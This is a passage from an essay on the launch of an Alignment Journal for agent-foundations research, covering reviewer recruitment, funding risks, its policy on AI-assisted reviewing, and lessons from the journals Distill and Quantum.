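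The organisers still have to persuade people outside the community to take part. A reader of the first announcement pointed out that phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" would make other academics feel that it wasn't meant for them. An organiser replied that this was just how the team tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language. The problem goes beyond this announcement, because agent foundations most needs reviewers who don't already talk that way.

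To find them, the managing editors are building tools based on language models. Many existing tools learn from citations which papers are related, so they miss the connection when two groups study the same question under different names and never cite each other. A language model may detect the similarity between their ideas. The Alignment Journal reports encouraging but only anecdotal results. Such a tool might have suggested a specialist on Gauthier for *Functional Decision Theory*. Editors can ignore any bad suggestions it makes.

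Dependence on donors is harder to avoid, because the journal charges authors nothing and pays its reviewers. Its funders care about AI risk and may lose interest if the papers turn out to be elegant but have little bearing on that risk. When a reader asked what would happen if an AI company offered money to make its own kind of research more prestigious, an organiser thought the risk of bias, or the appearance of it, would outweigh the value of the money. The organiser thought gifts from individual employees of such companies were more likely, and said the journal would consider them. The journal hopes to have a broad group of funders eventually, and has promised to keep accepted papers online even if it closes.

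Authors and reviewers may use AI freely, but they are responsible for every claim, and reviewers must disclose whether they used it. Editors will get an automated report on each submission, listing errors they can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. Reviewers may later see a more thorough machine-written review, but only after submitting their own, so that it doesn't influence them.

In the largest trial of machine reviewing so far, the AI conference AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one AI-written review, for less than $1 a paper. In a survey, authors and conference reviewers rated these above human reviews on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. Their most common specific complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. The models have improved since then, but if the pattern holds, machines will help most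 with the Alignment Journal's correctness criterion, and scarce human experts will still have to judge insight and value, on which most deconfusion papers will succeed or fail. A fluent machine-written essay that seems to clarify something could take up a lot of those experts' time.

### Distill and Quantum

Distill, a machine-learning journal that Chris Olah and Shan Carter helped found in 2017, was also meant to reward clarity. It published beautifully designed explanations, many with interactive diagrams, and researchers admired it. Its volunteer editors suspended it indefinitely in 2021. They were burned out, partly because of the time they spent helping authors improve their articles, and they found that helping an author conflicted with judging the result. They had also come to doubt that such articles needed a journal, since authors could publish them on their own websites.

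ILIAD's editors named Distill as an inspiration and had its closure in mind. They had only about 25 submissions, so they expected to be both mentors and judges for a while, and planned to separate the roles if the proceedings grew. The Alignment Journal has given up interactive diagrams because they take too much work, and it has paid staff who help with formatting. Distill's editors doubted whether it was needed, but this concern applies less to the new journal, because authors who publish on their own websites get neither an expert referee nor a publication that a university will count.

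Quantum, a roughly ten-year-old quantum science journal, is a more hopeful precedent. It reviews papers that are already on a preprint server and relies on volunteers. It charges about $700 to publish a paper but waives the fee for almost anyone who asks. The managing editors of the Alignment Journal consider it probably the most successful new physics journal of the past twenty years. One of the organisers, who sometimes reviews for Quantum, had not seen large numbers of bad papers and thought desk rejection was enough to keep them out.

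But volunteer journals can struggle to keep up as submissions grow. *(Another) Call for Editors at the Open Journal of Astrophysics!* (telescoper, 2026) reports that the journal's submissions are still rising and that its editorial board needs more help to handle them.

Quantum also had an easier task than the Alignment Journal. Physicists already agreed on what made a good quantum information paper, and many could review one, so Quantum's founders only had to offer a cheaper and fairer way to publish. The Alignment Journal has to build a reputation while its editors are still working out what to reward.

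The journal's early authors bear much of the risk. For an independent researcher without a doctorate, any permanent, peer-reviewed publication is probably better than a forum post. But a philosopher with a paper good enough for *The Journal of Philosophy* would be choosing an unknown journal over a famous one, and couldn't publish the paper in the famous one later. The managing editors plan to give awards to outstanding papers, so that hiring committees can consider more than the journal's name. The awards will have little influence until the journal has published papers that researchers elsewhere wish they had written, and some of those papers will have to come from authors who had other options.
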